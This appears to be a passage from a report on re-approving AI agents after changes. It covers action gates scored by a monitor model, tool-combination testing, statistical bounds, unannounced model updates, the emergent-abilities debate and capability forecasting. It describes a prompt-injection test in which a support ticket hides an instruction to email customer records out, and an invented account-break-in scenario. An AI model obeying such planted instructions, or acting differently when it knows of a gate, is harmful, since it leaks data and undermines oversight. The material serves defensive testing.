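- The market enters conditions in which nobody has tested the agent. Its limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000, and it can no longer trade with real money or place an order by itself. This change is authority-material, although the agent is exactly the same.

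With this distinction, a deployer has an option between ignoring a change and starting a full review. It can recheck the evidence that the change affects, and it will often conclude that the agent may keep running.

Shajari tested the software in six scenarios on a simulated trading system. The software refused actions that the owner had not declared, reduced the agent's authority after someone substituted a model that had been assessed less, and restored authority when the market returned to normal. It ignored a change to the dashboard theme. When the agent's authority was reduced after an order had been authorised, the software blocked the order before it reached the simulated broker. In the remaining scenario, two owners with different policies saw the same evidence. One policy cut the limit to $1,000, while the other allowed $5,000 and continued live trading.

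These were regression tests, which check that software follows its own rules. They didn't measure how often the method would catch a dangerous change in practice, or compare it with a simpler method. They also didn't cover a relevant change that leaves authority unchanged. In a separate prototype, a full recalculation took under 4 microseconds, so computing time is not much of an obstacle. Most of the effort goes into declaring what each piece of evidence depends on. If staff forget a dependency, the software will treat a dangerous change as irrelevant, and Shajari considers detecting such unknown dependencies an unsolved problem.

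### What old logs can settle

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, start from records the deployer already has, and ask how much they establish about a change before anyone makes it. In their main example, a second model scores each action the agent proposes, with higher scores for riskier actions. A gate then uses the score to allow the action, end the run, or refuse the action and let the agent try something else. The current gate allows everything, and the deployer wants a stricter one. The method has five steps:

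1. Declare. The deployer describes the change, sets the limits for approving it, and decides how to count a run that the new gate ends early.
2. Replay. It applies the new gate to the recorded scores until the point where the gate would first have acted differently. If four actions scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the gate blocks anything above 0.94, that point is the third action.
3. Read. If the gate would never have acted differently, the log already contains the outcome. If the gate would have ended the run, the deployer counts the harm done up to then.
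4. Resolve. If the gate would have refused the action and let the agent continue, no log shows what the agent would have done next. The deployer can restore a saved copy of the agent's workspace from just before the refusal and run the agent from there. Otherwise it has to assume the best and worst outcomes.
5. Decide. It compares the result with the limits from the first step, or identifies the evidence it still needs.

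If q₀ is the share of runs that the log already shows to be harmful under the new gate, and m is the share whose outcome is still open, then

q₀ ≤ P(harm) ≤ q₀ + m

New runs are needed only to narrow the gap of m. The method assumes that nothing else has changed since the log was recorded and that the agent does not behave differently because it knows about the change.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on 7,200 logged runs of an agent working at a command line in a sandbox. They counted breaking a declared rule as harm. They considered two gates that refuse risky actions and let the agent try again. They would approve a gate if they could show with 95% confidence that the harm rate was at most 25% and the task success rate at least 37%.

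| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate would act | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, after targeted reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Decline | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. Rerunning only the cases it left open led to the same decisions as live testing both gates, with 15% as many agent calls. This comparison overstates the savings because the live tests were larger than necessary. The reruns used about half as many calls as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions reliably, not counting the calls used to produce the original log.

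The shortcut of treating every refusal as the end of the run gives gate 1 a harm rate of 24.45%, just under the limit. A deployer who relied on that figure would have wrongly approved the gate.

The contents of the log also matter. For 300 runs with a gate that ends the run, Zhao and colleagues could show that harm was at most 6.4% if the log recorded when each harmful act happened. Without those times, they could show only that it was at most 15.9%, because they could not tell whether the harm came before the gate would have acted. A deployer has to decide whether to record such details before it knows which change it will want to assess.

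The method helped much less when the model changed. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so the deployer would have to test it from scratch. The experiments used one family of fairly small models, which were not trying to evade oversight, and none of the main experiments added a tool. The harm rates were also far higher than most companies would accept, so the results don't show how well the method works for rare failures.

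### A coding agent gains an email tool

Suppose a company's coding agent has ten tools. Four give it access to confidential information by letting it read source files, search the code, read the internal wiki and query the customer database. Two let it read text written by outsiders, in support tickets and on approved documentation websites. The other four let it edit files, run commands in a sandbox without internet access, run tests and open pull requests. The company now wants to add a tool that sends email.

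The email tool can combine with each of the ten old tools, which makes 10 new pairs. It can also combine with any two of them, which makes 45 new triples:

- pairs: C(11, 2) − C(10, 2) = 55 − 45 = 10
- triples: C(11, 3) − C(10, 3) = 165 − 120 = 45

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are 56 new sets of up to three tools, including email by itself. If the company counted sets of every size, 1,024 would include email, since each added tool doubles the number of possible sets.

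Much of the old evidence still applies. The sandbox still has no internet access, the database account is still read-only, and people still approve merges, so earlier tests of those controls are still valid. Tasks that the agent completed with the ten old tools are still evidence of what it can do with them. But the reviewers may have accepted the agent's access to customer records because it had no way to send them out of the company, and now it does.

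The evidence about the agent's habits is harder to classify. Email now appears in the model's list of tools during every task, even those unrelated to email, and this may change its choices. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues told an agent about a gate, it abandoned 181 of 400 runs, more than predicted from the logs of agents that didn't know about the gate. Strictly, then, the company can't assume that old logs still describe the agent's behavior, even on tasks where it never sends a message.

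The proposals treat the tool differently depending on how the company sets it up. Hsu and colleagues class messages to outsiders as external communication, which is hard to reverse and which their example coding agent isn't allowed to carry out. Adding that ability would ordinarily void the profile. If the agent only drafts emails for a person to send, drafting falls in a class the profile already includes, and the company may need much less testing. Shajari's proposed software would block the agent from sending anything until the owner added email to the agent's declared authority. If the agent is told to write only to colleagues but its account can reach anyone, Burugupalli and colleagues would rate it as able to write to anyone.

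The company could choose its tests by asking what each tool contributes to a possible accident or attack:

| What could go wrong | Tools involved | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes to the wrong person | Email alone | 1 |
| It includes confidential information in a legitimate message | Email and one of the four confidential sources | 4 |
| A faulty program leads it to send the same message hundreds of times | Email and the command tool | 1 |
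| An outsider's text tells it to send out confidential information | Email, one of the two outside sources and one of the four confidential sources | 8 |

That makes 14 cases instead of 56. In the last group, testers might write a support ticket that asks for help with a bug but contains a hidden instruction to email customer records to an outside address. They would use invented records and a mail server that delivers nothing. The agent should have all eleven tools in every test so that it can take a longer route, such as copying the records into a file first.

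Testers should also start from realistic conditions. Zhao and colleagues studied a task in which one agent hands over to another. The second agent's harm rate was 11.5% in live use, but 17.8% when they tested it in a clean workspace. When they started it from saved copies of the first agent's workspace, the rate was about 12%. For the coding agent, this suggests testing on copies of real projects, including their half-finished files.

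The company can reduce testing by restricting the email tool. If the mail server accepts only colleagues' addresses, and that restriction works, the worst leaks become impossible however the agent behaves. If the harness provides the email tool only for one kind of task, such as announcing a new software release, the model has the same tools as before in all its other tasks.

### What 300 runs without a failure show

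Suppose the company runs one of these tests 300 times and the agent never leaks anything. If the true chance of a leak in each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 300 the bound is about 1%. The result is therefore compatible with up to about 100 leaks in 10,000 runs, which a busy agent could complete in a few weeks. Stronger claims quickly become expensive:

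| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 10,000 runs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 13% | 1,300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The first row is there because the company has 14 cases. If it spreads 300 runs evenly over them, each case gets about 21, which is too few for a clean result to rule out much about any single case.

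The formula also holds only if the test runs resemble the runs the company cares about. Running the same support ticket 300 times shows how the agent handles that ticket, but not how it handles tickets in general. Even a varied sample is weak evidence that the agent is safe from an attacker, who can try many tickets, find one that works and use it repeatedly. A limit that the mail server enforces usually does more to protect against attacks than another thousand test runs.

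Targeted testing can achieve more with the same number of runs if the change affects only some tasks. Suppose the company offers the email tool in just 5% of tasks and sees no failures in 300 runs of those tasks. With m as the share of tasks affected, the bound on new failures across all tasks is

m · 3/n = 0.05 · 0.01 = 0.0005

That is at most about 5 in 10,000. Testing a random mixture of all tasks would require around 6,000 clean runs to give the same bound. The calculation holds only if the change does not affect the other 95% of tasks.

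The estimate also depends on how closely the tests match live use. Zhao and colleagues show that if the outcome probabilities in restored runs are off by up to γ, the overall estimate can be off by up to m · γ, no matter how many runs the deployer adds. With m = 5% and γ = 2%, the possible error is 10 in 10,000, twice the bound from the 300 runs. The company would then learn more by making its tests more realistic than by running more of them.

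### Small changes that add up

Suppose the coding agent got its tools one at a time: support tickets in March, the customer database in May and email in July. A reviewer who looked only at each new tool could reasonably have approved all three. Reading tickets is harmless by itself, the database account is read-only, and many programs send email. The danger comes from the combination, so the July reviewer has to consider email together with the tools the agent already has. The experts whom Burugupalli and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about agents that choose trial sites. Each part of such a system can work correctly and the final ranking can still be misleading, for example because one part didn't pass on how many patients a site could take.

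Small changes can also add up without any such combination. If each of 20 changes raises the agent's failure rate by 0.2 percentage points, a test of 300 runs will almost never detect any one of them. Together they raise the rate from, say, 1% to 5%. In 300 runs, the company would then expect about 15 failures instead of 3, and it would probably notice the difference if it compared the agent with the last fully reviewed version.

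Screening errors also accumulate. If a screen wrongly passes one material change in ten, the chance that it passes at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The old logs also become less useful. If each change leaves 90% of the logged runs representative, and the changes affect runs independently, only about 35% are still representative after ten changes.

An expiry date limits the damage, as a developer's calendar trigger does. Hsu and colleagues also mention a stricter version that would automatically revoke a profile every so many days unless someone reconfirmed it with fresh information. The software that Shajari proposes compares current conditions with those under which the evidence holds, so it would eventually detect a slow drift past the recorded limit, but only in conditions that somebody thought to record.

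Large platforms have too many combinations of skills and tools to test them all. Hsu and colleagues report that the payments company Stripe connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, which makes about half a million possible pairs. They suggest giving such a platform its own profile, with a software-enforced ceiling on what any of its agents can do. Reviewers would test the ceiling thoroughly and could examine most agents more lightly. But a single flaw in the ceiling would invalidate the profile of every agent that relies on it.

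### Updates that the supplier doesn't announce

A deployer can screen only the changes it knows about. If the supplier changes a model but keeps its name, the deployer's settings look the same even though the most important part of the agent is different. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a change breaks their assumption that nothing else has changed and makes the old logs unrepresentative.

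The other proposals also depend on someone noticing the change. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a bank's profile for an agent is suspended as soon as the vendor ships a new model version, and the bank's governance committee sees this the same day. That works if the vendor announces the version. Shajari proposes that the software record a digest of the model, a short code that changes if the model file does. But a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have the file, so it can't calculate the digest itself.

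The company can ask its supplier for fixed versions and advance notice of changes. It can also rerun stored tasks every day and compare the results. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which ran on servers they controlled, an unchanged model with the same inputs and random seeds reproduced every logged run, so any difference would have been a warning. A hosted model's answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed, because of how the supplier groups requests, so the company usually has to compare success rates instead.

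Such comparisons detect only fairly large changes. If an agent normally completes 80% of 200 stored tasks, chance alone can easily make two independent rounds differ by up to 8 percentage points. A supplier could also alter how the agent responds to hidden instructions in a ticket without changing the success rate, so the daily set should include some of the 14 email cases as well as ordinary work.

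### Re-testing everything or only what changed

The case for re-testing everything after a change is that nobody has to guess which parts of the agent it affects. Such guesses can be wrong because a new tool appears in the model's context during every task, and deployers' lists of dependencies will have gaps. For example, full re-testing may reveal that adding an email tool has made the agent worse at fixing bugs, which no one would have thought to check.

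None of the old tests involves email, so to re-test the agent thoroughly, the company has to write tests for the new combinations as well as repeat the old ones. The table shows what this might cost with 300 runs for each set or case, at an assumed €0.50 per run. That price excludes the time people spend reading the results.

| Approach | What the company tests | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | All 231 sets of up to three tools | 69,300 | €34,650 |
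| Everything new | The 56 sets that include email | 16,800 | €8,400 |
| Targeted | The 14 chosen cases, plus 300 ordinary tasks | 4,500 | €2,250 |

With one such change a week, re-testing everything would cost about €1.8 million a year, compared with €117,000 for targeted tests. It would also delay improvements, including security fixes, and staff might combine or conceal changes to avoid the wait.

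Targeted testing takes less work because someone has decided in advance what can go wrong, and this is also its main weakness. The 300 ordinary tasks partly make up for it because they can reveal common side effects that nobody predicted, though they won't reveal rare ones.

How much the company re-tests should depend on the kind of change. If the model changes, the company should re-test everything, because any of the agent's decisions may be different and the old logs may not match any of the new runs. Targeted tests are reasonable for a new tool if software outside the agent limits what the tool can do and the company also schedules full re-tests. If the email tool can write to anyone during any task, and the agent has access to customer records, the company has much less reason to assume that the tool will affect only the 14 cases it chose.

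## Whether new abilities appear suddenly

Re-testing everything after a change of model is expensive, and companies would have less need to do it if abilities always grew gradually. A small upgrade would then be a small change, and light testing would be enough. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether abilities do grow this way. The worry about sudden abilities can be set out as an argument:

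1. Large language models can do some things that smaller ones can't.
2. As models grow, their scores on these tasks stay near the level of guessing and then rise sharply.
3. So nobody can tell from the scores of smaller models that the ability is coming, or when.
4. So a reviewer can't use tests of one model to rule out an ability in its successor.

Most of the dispute is about whether the rise is really sharp.

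### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, which corresponded to a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than the 25% expected from guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

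The best-known curve of ability against model size is for three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey, cites figures from an earlier study by Ganguli and co-authors. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The figures include no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so they show a large rise but not how abrupt it was.

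Wei and colleagues didn't claim that an ability always appears at the same model size. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models trained with more compute did not. Better training data may explain the difference. A reviewer therefore can't rule out an ability just because a model is smaller than the first one that had it.

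Explanations for a missing ability can also be wrong. GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture might be why. PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later beat chance on the same test without the architectural change they had proposed.

The prompt also affects whether an ability seems absent. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Lu and co-authors (2023) on four model families and 22 tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. Berti and colleagues doubt that this finding applies to newer models.

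### The argument that the jumps come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that sharp jumps mostly come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model's chance p of getting each digit of an answer right improves smoothly as the model grows. If the test gives credit only when all L digits are right, and errors are independent, then

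P(whole answer right) = p^L

The three-digit sums can serve as an example. If every answer has three digits, the formula gives the accuracy per digit that would produce each published score:

| Model size | Whole answer right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

Whole-answer accuracy rises by about 6 points per doubling in model size between the first two models and by about 19 points between the last two, so progress seems to speed up. Per-digit accuracy rises by about 19 points per doubling at first and then by about 13, so it shows no acceleration.

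Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways:

- They gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. When they scored the same outputs by how many corrections each answer needed, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. A test with too few questions had made a small ability look like none.
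- They examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under just two of the 39 scoring methods, both of which give no partial credit. They then rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, and the jumps disappeared.
- They created jumps on purpose. A family of small image networks became steadily better at reconstructing pictures, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the score counted only pictures with an error below a cut-off.

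Schaeffer and colleagues say that some of the reported abilities seem to be mirages, but that language models may still have emergent ones. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability that models assigned to the right answers rose even while their accuracy stayed near chance. But three tasks that required written answers still showed jumps under scores that allow partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some partial-credit scores can also change abruptly. In their simulations, BLEU, which compares runs of consecutive words with a reference answer, fell steeply when the error rate rose only slightly.

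Berti and colleagues object to using a gentler score for arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, only one digit needs correcting, but the answer is wrong by 7,000. They also point out that GPT-3's accuracy on the longer answers still rose from below 10% in the smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest. Both objections are good reasons to care whether the whole answer is correct, but they don't show that the underlying skill changed abruptly.

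### Fifty correct steps

The same arithmetic matters more for agents, because their tasks have many steps. If a task needs 50 correct steps in a row, and each step succeeds with probability p, the agent completes it with probability p⁵⁰:

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

Each row has a tenth as many errors per step as the one above. Raising the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99 turns an agent that almost always fails the task into one that usually succeeds, but the gain looks modest to a reviewer who measures single steps.

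The rise is less steep if reliability improves in smaller stages. If each upgrade halves the error rate, starting from 10%, success on the whole task goes from 0.5% to 8%, 28%, 53%, 73% and 86%. How abrupt the change seems therefore depends on how much the agent improves between tests.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't true even of the digits in a sum. In practice, errors often cluster. For example, an agent might get every step right on 90% of tasks and every step wrong on the other 10%. Its average reliability per step would be 0.90, but it would complete 90% of tasks instead of the 0.5% calculated by assuming independence. A reviewer therefore can't work out how often an agent completes its tasks from the average alone.

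The calculation also assumes that a single error ruins the task. Agents can often notice a failed command and try again. If an agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors, its effective reliability per step is

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)

With p = 0.90 and c = 0.9, p′ is 0.99, so an agent that repairs nine errors in ten completes 61% of the tasks, even though it makes as many errors as before. Error correction can also make progress look more sudden. Suppose an upgrade raises p from 0.90 to 0.95 for an agent that can't repair its errors. Its success rate rises from 0.5% to 8% if it still can't repair them after the upgrade, but to 61% if it can then repair 80% of them.

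An agent can correct only the errors that it can detect and undo. For example, it may be able to rewrite a faulty program, but it can't take back an email it has sent.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

If the scoring argument is right, the jumps should disappear with a continuous measure. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and several later studies found jumps that remained.

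Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss instead of size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity, which OpenAI's leaders have proposed as a shared trigger, is the exponential of the loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and repeatedly tested them on 12 sets of questions during training.

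Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two exams and two sets of maths problems), all three models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous measures, and the threshold remained. One measure was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which had made the jumps disappear for Schaeffer and colleagues. For a question with C options, it is

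Brier score = Σⱼ (yⱼ − qⱼ)²

where qⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. On a four-option exam, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A scores 1.5 on average, if the correct answers are evenly spread. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither knows anything about the questions, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has become less overconfident. In the experiment, the Brier score fell smoothly at first, but it didn't get below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

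Du and colleagues suspect that the smooth LaMDA curves have the same explanation, and that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance. This part of their reply is weaker than their own experiment because they had to guess how the published scores had been scaled.

They found a delayed start followed by steady progress, rather than a sudden jump. So even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that performance seldom jumps, someone extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would still fail to predict the ability.

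Later work supports parts of this account. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that models of different sizes gained the ability to recall earlier sequences at similar losses, with the smallest model as a partial exception. But two related recall abilities appeared at different losses, about 0.065 and a little over 0.1, so a single loss threshold won't work for every ability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes sudden, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

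The survey by Berti and colleagues describes an experiment by Gu and co-authors (2025) that also suggests a cause. The researchers trained models on ordinary web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. The models memorised almost none of the biographies when their share was below a critical level, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, but began to learn them once the share passed that level. The change was sharp even when the researchers measured it by loss, which is continuous. They attribute it to a model's limited capacity, which training uses where it reduces the loss most. If biographies make up a tiny part of the training text, learning them reduces the loss less than other uses of that capacity until the model grows or their share increases.

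Loss is still an unreliable warning sign when the training data changes. Berti and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Elhady and co-authors (2025) continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on new languages such as Basque. One version was trained only on the new language, and the other's data included 20% English. The two ended up with almost the same perplexity in the new language, so a review trigger based on perplexity would not have distinguished them. Yet their scores on other tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the version trained with English gained eight points within 2,000 training steps, while the other never improved much.

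### Different results from the same recipe

Most scaling curves use one training run for each model size. But training is partly random. A number called the random seed determines the model's starting weights, among other things, so two models with the same design and data can turn out differently.

Berti and colleagues describe in detail a 2026 paper on this question by Zhao and co-authors, which is separate from AGENT-RISK. Zhao and co-authors trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random seed. Near the size at which the ability seemed to appear, the models split into those that had learned the task and those that had not. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose smoothly, and so did the average accuracy among them. Because each run either succeeded or failed, a curve with one run per size could look sharp or smooth by chance.

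For example, suppose the chance of success is 20% for a small model, 40% for a medium one and 60% for a large one. A researcher who trains one of each has a 29% chance (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6) of seeing two failures and then a success, a pattern that looks like an ability emerging in the largest model.

The researchers also tested this on two Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the models' final layers and continued training them with 80 random seeds on a mixture of web text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% or 20% of the mixture, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the results formed a single group, even with a continuous score. This is good evidence that scoring alone doesn't create the split. However, the models were small, and resetting the final layers isn't the same as training from scratch, which would have cost far more.

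The random seed matters to a reviewer when a developer retrains a model with the same recipe, because the new model may have an ability the old one lacked even if the developer didn't intend to improve it. A smaller model may also have failed a test because of its seed, so its failure is weaker evidence about a larger model.

According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) made a much broader comparison, of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. Scores changed continuously with size on all twelve, although they sometimes fell as models grew. This counts against the idea that each ability switches on at a particular size. It is weaker evidence about any single model, because if different models jump at different sizes, the average over thousands of them will be smooth.

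Some critics think benchmark curves can't settle whether an ability is emergent. Krakauer and co-authors (2025), whom Berti and colleagues largely follow, would call an ability emergent only if researchers could find a new, simpler mechanism inside the model that explains it. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also argues that the debates over metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. These critics may be right in theory, but a reviewer has to deal with a dangerous ability whether or not anyone has found its mechanism.

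The evidence no longer supports the view that all the jumps are artefacts of scoring. The original curves are also too simple, because the point at which an ability appears can change with the data, the training and the random seed.

### Smooth, predictable and still abrupt

People on both sides often run three questions together: whether the underlying skill improves smoothly, whether anyone can predict the ability, and whether the usable ability arrives abruptly. The answers can differ:

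- A smooth change can be hard to predict. Wei and colleagues saw steady improvement in the probabilities that models gave to right answers, but it didn't tell them at what size accuracy would start to rise.
- A sharp change can be predictable. Once Du and colleagues knew that one model's exam scores began to rise at a loss of about 2.2, they could have expected the same of another model with the same design and training data.
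- A smooth and predictable change can still produce an abrupt one in what people can do with the agent, as in the 50-step task.

The last case matters most for approval. Suppose a reviewer tests whether an agent can break into a simulated company network, which takes 50 correct steps. In March, the agent's reliability per step is 0.90, so the reviewer has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes in 20 attempts. The agent gets approval partly because it seems unable to carry out the attack. In September, a new model raises reliability to 0.99, and about 12 of 20 attempts succeed.

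Schaeffer and colleagues could be entirely right about this agent. Its underlying skill may have improved smoothly all summer, as a better measure would have shown. In March it already completed about nine steps on average before its first error, so a reviewer who recorded this would have known that it could already do part of the task. But however the agent is scored, the company's network was safe from it in March and isn't in September.

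The strict score is also the right one for this danger, because an intruder who gets stuck at step 40 may not steal anything. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people care about. A score with partial credit better describes dangers where each correct step adds to the damage, such as an agent leaking customer records one at a time.

Release schedules can make the change even more abrupt. A developer may see an ability grow over months of training, but its customers get all of that growth on the day they switch models.

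### Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models trained to predict text and tested on short questions. Agents in 2026 also go through reinforcement learning, reason at length before they act, and use tools. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing role for learning after training, while a model is in use. Parameter counts and training loss don't measure this later learning.

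Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable at particular tasks without making it better at predicting text in general. The loss thresholds are therefore little help in predicting which abilities it will add, and Du and colleagues list training methods among the factors they didn't study. The arithmetic of multi-step tasks still applies, however each step became more reliable. Results may well differ between seeds too, because reinforcement learning also involves chance, but the experiments with hundreds of seeds didn't test this.

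Reasoning can be lengthened a little at a time, and the results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 suggest fairly gradual gains. In the Standard harness, its score rose at each step from low effort to the maximum, although it scored higher with no reasoning than at low effort. These scores are averages over many games, so they could hide sudden progress in a single game. Extra reasoning also gives an agent more chances to notice its mistakes, and the 50-step example shows how much this can help.

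An added tool or technique may help only larger models. Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step did no better than ordinary prompting until training compute reached about 10²³ operations. One method of training models to follow instructions made performance worse in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but better in one with roughly 100 billion. Researchers later got similar training to work in smaller models. A company that finds a planning tool doesn't help its agent should therefore test the tool again when it changes the model.

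Adding a tool is abrupt by nature, because the agent either has it or doesn't. Suppose that 10 of the 50 steps are calculations, which the agent gets right 80% of the time, and that its reliability on the other 40 steps is 0.999. It completes the task with probability

0.8¹⁰ · 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 10%

If a calculator raises the success rate on the 10 weak steps to 0.999 as well, the agent succeeds 95% of the time. The model is no better at arithmetic, and its size and training loss are the same, so a scaling curve would show no change.

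## Forecasting which additions will change risk

To decide whether an addition needs a review, a company has to forecast what the agent will be able to do afterwards and whether that ability changes the chance or size of any harm. Before attaching a calculator, for example, it would want to know if the tool will raise the agent's success rate from 10% to 95%. Researchers have worked mostly on forecasting capability, but even an accurate forecast of capability can be a poor guide to risk.

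### A large gain that changes nothing

Imagine a criminal who uses an agent to break into employees' accounts. The agent has to complete four steps, and in this invented example its developer improves it twice:

| Step | Original agent | After a large gain in writing | After a small gain at the login check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right employee | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Write a message that the employee answers | 50% | 95% | 95% |
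| Obtain the password | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Pass the second login check | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Whole break-in | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |

If the steps are independent, the chance of a break-in is the four success rates multiplied together. The criminal still can't get in after the agent's writing improves by 45 points, but when its success at the login check then improves by 5 points, 10,000 attempts lead to about 171 break-ins.

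If pⱼ is the agent's success rate at step j, a gain of Δpⱼ at that step changes the chance of a break-in by

ΔP = Δpⱼ · (product of the success rates at the other steps)

The agent's chance of completing the task is the product of its success rates on the four steps. While it always fails the login check, that chance stays at zero however much the other three steps improve. The success rates on those three steps are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.4, which multiply to about 0.34, so each percentage point gained on the login check adds about a third of a point to the chance of completing the task. A reviewer who knows which step the agent fails can therefore tell which additions to worry about.

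The better writing mattered once the agent improved at the login check. With the original writing, that improvement would have led to 90 break-ins instead of 171. A reviewer who approves an upgrade because the agent still fails at some step should record which step, since a later addition may let the agent complete it.

The expected harm also depends on how many attempts people make and how much damage each success does:

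expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

If a company gives its staff physical security keys, the chance of an agent getting past the login step might fall back to zero, however good the agent is. Forecasting harm therefore requires knowledge of attackers and safeguards that no test of the agent can provide.

### Fine-tuning a weaker model

The hardest abilities to forecast are those that current models lack entirely, because a row of scores at the level of guessing has no slope to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some information out of such models. If they trained a weak model a little further on examples of the task, it began to beat chance earlier than it would have with prompting alone, and more examples moved that point earlier still. The method uses this shift to work backwards:

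1. Save copies of a model at several stages of its training. All of them should still be guessing at the task.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of task data, D. The most useful amounts are the smallest ones that still produce some ability, often a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount, find the training loss at which the fine-tuned copies start to beat chance.
4. Fit a curve to how that point moves as D changes.
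5. Follow the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is the loss at which an ordinary, prompted model should gain the ability.

Snell and colleagues describe the start of an ability with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the rate of improvement once it starts, and E is the loss at which it starts. They model the shift as

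E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

and estimate k, α and C from the fine-tuned copies.

They tested the method on four question sets that larger public models could already handle, so that they could check the predictions. The sets covered exam questions, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. On all four, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. In some cases they could make the prediction using only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared.

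An error of 0.1 could span a whole generation of models, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are only 0.08 apart on OpenAI's internal measure. This comparison is rough because the two scales use different text. The method produces a range of possible starting points, with a fairly long tail, and a cautious reviewer would use the early end of that range instead of the most likely value.

The fourfold lead equals the growth in Effective Compute that triggered a new assessment under Anthropic's old rule. At best, the method could therefore have given a developer warning one assessment interval ahead, with no margin for better harnesses or forecast errors.

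The method requires the model's weights, the saved copies and a supply of worked examples. A company that rents a model has neither the weights nor the saved copies. For a dangerous task, the examples might be successful attacks, which few people should be collecting. The method predicts when a prompted model will start to answer questions correctly, but an agent might get past the same difficulty by using a tool.

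### Trends across many public models

Once models have some success at a task, forecasters can extend the trend. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of doing this with public data, since developers seldom publish how much compute they used. Two predict a test score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, then use that to predict the score.

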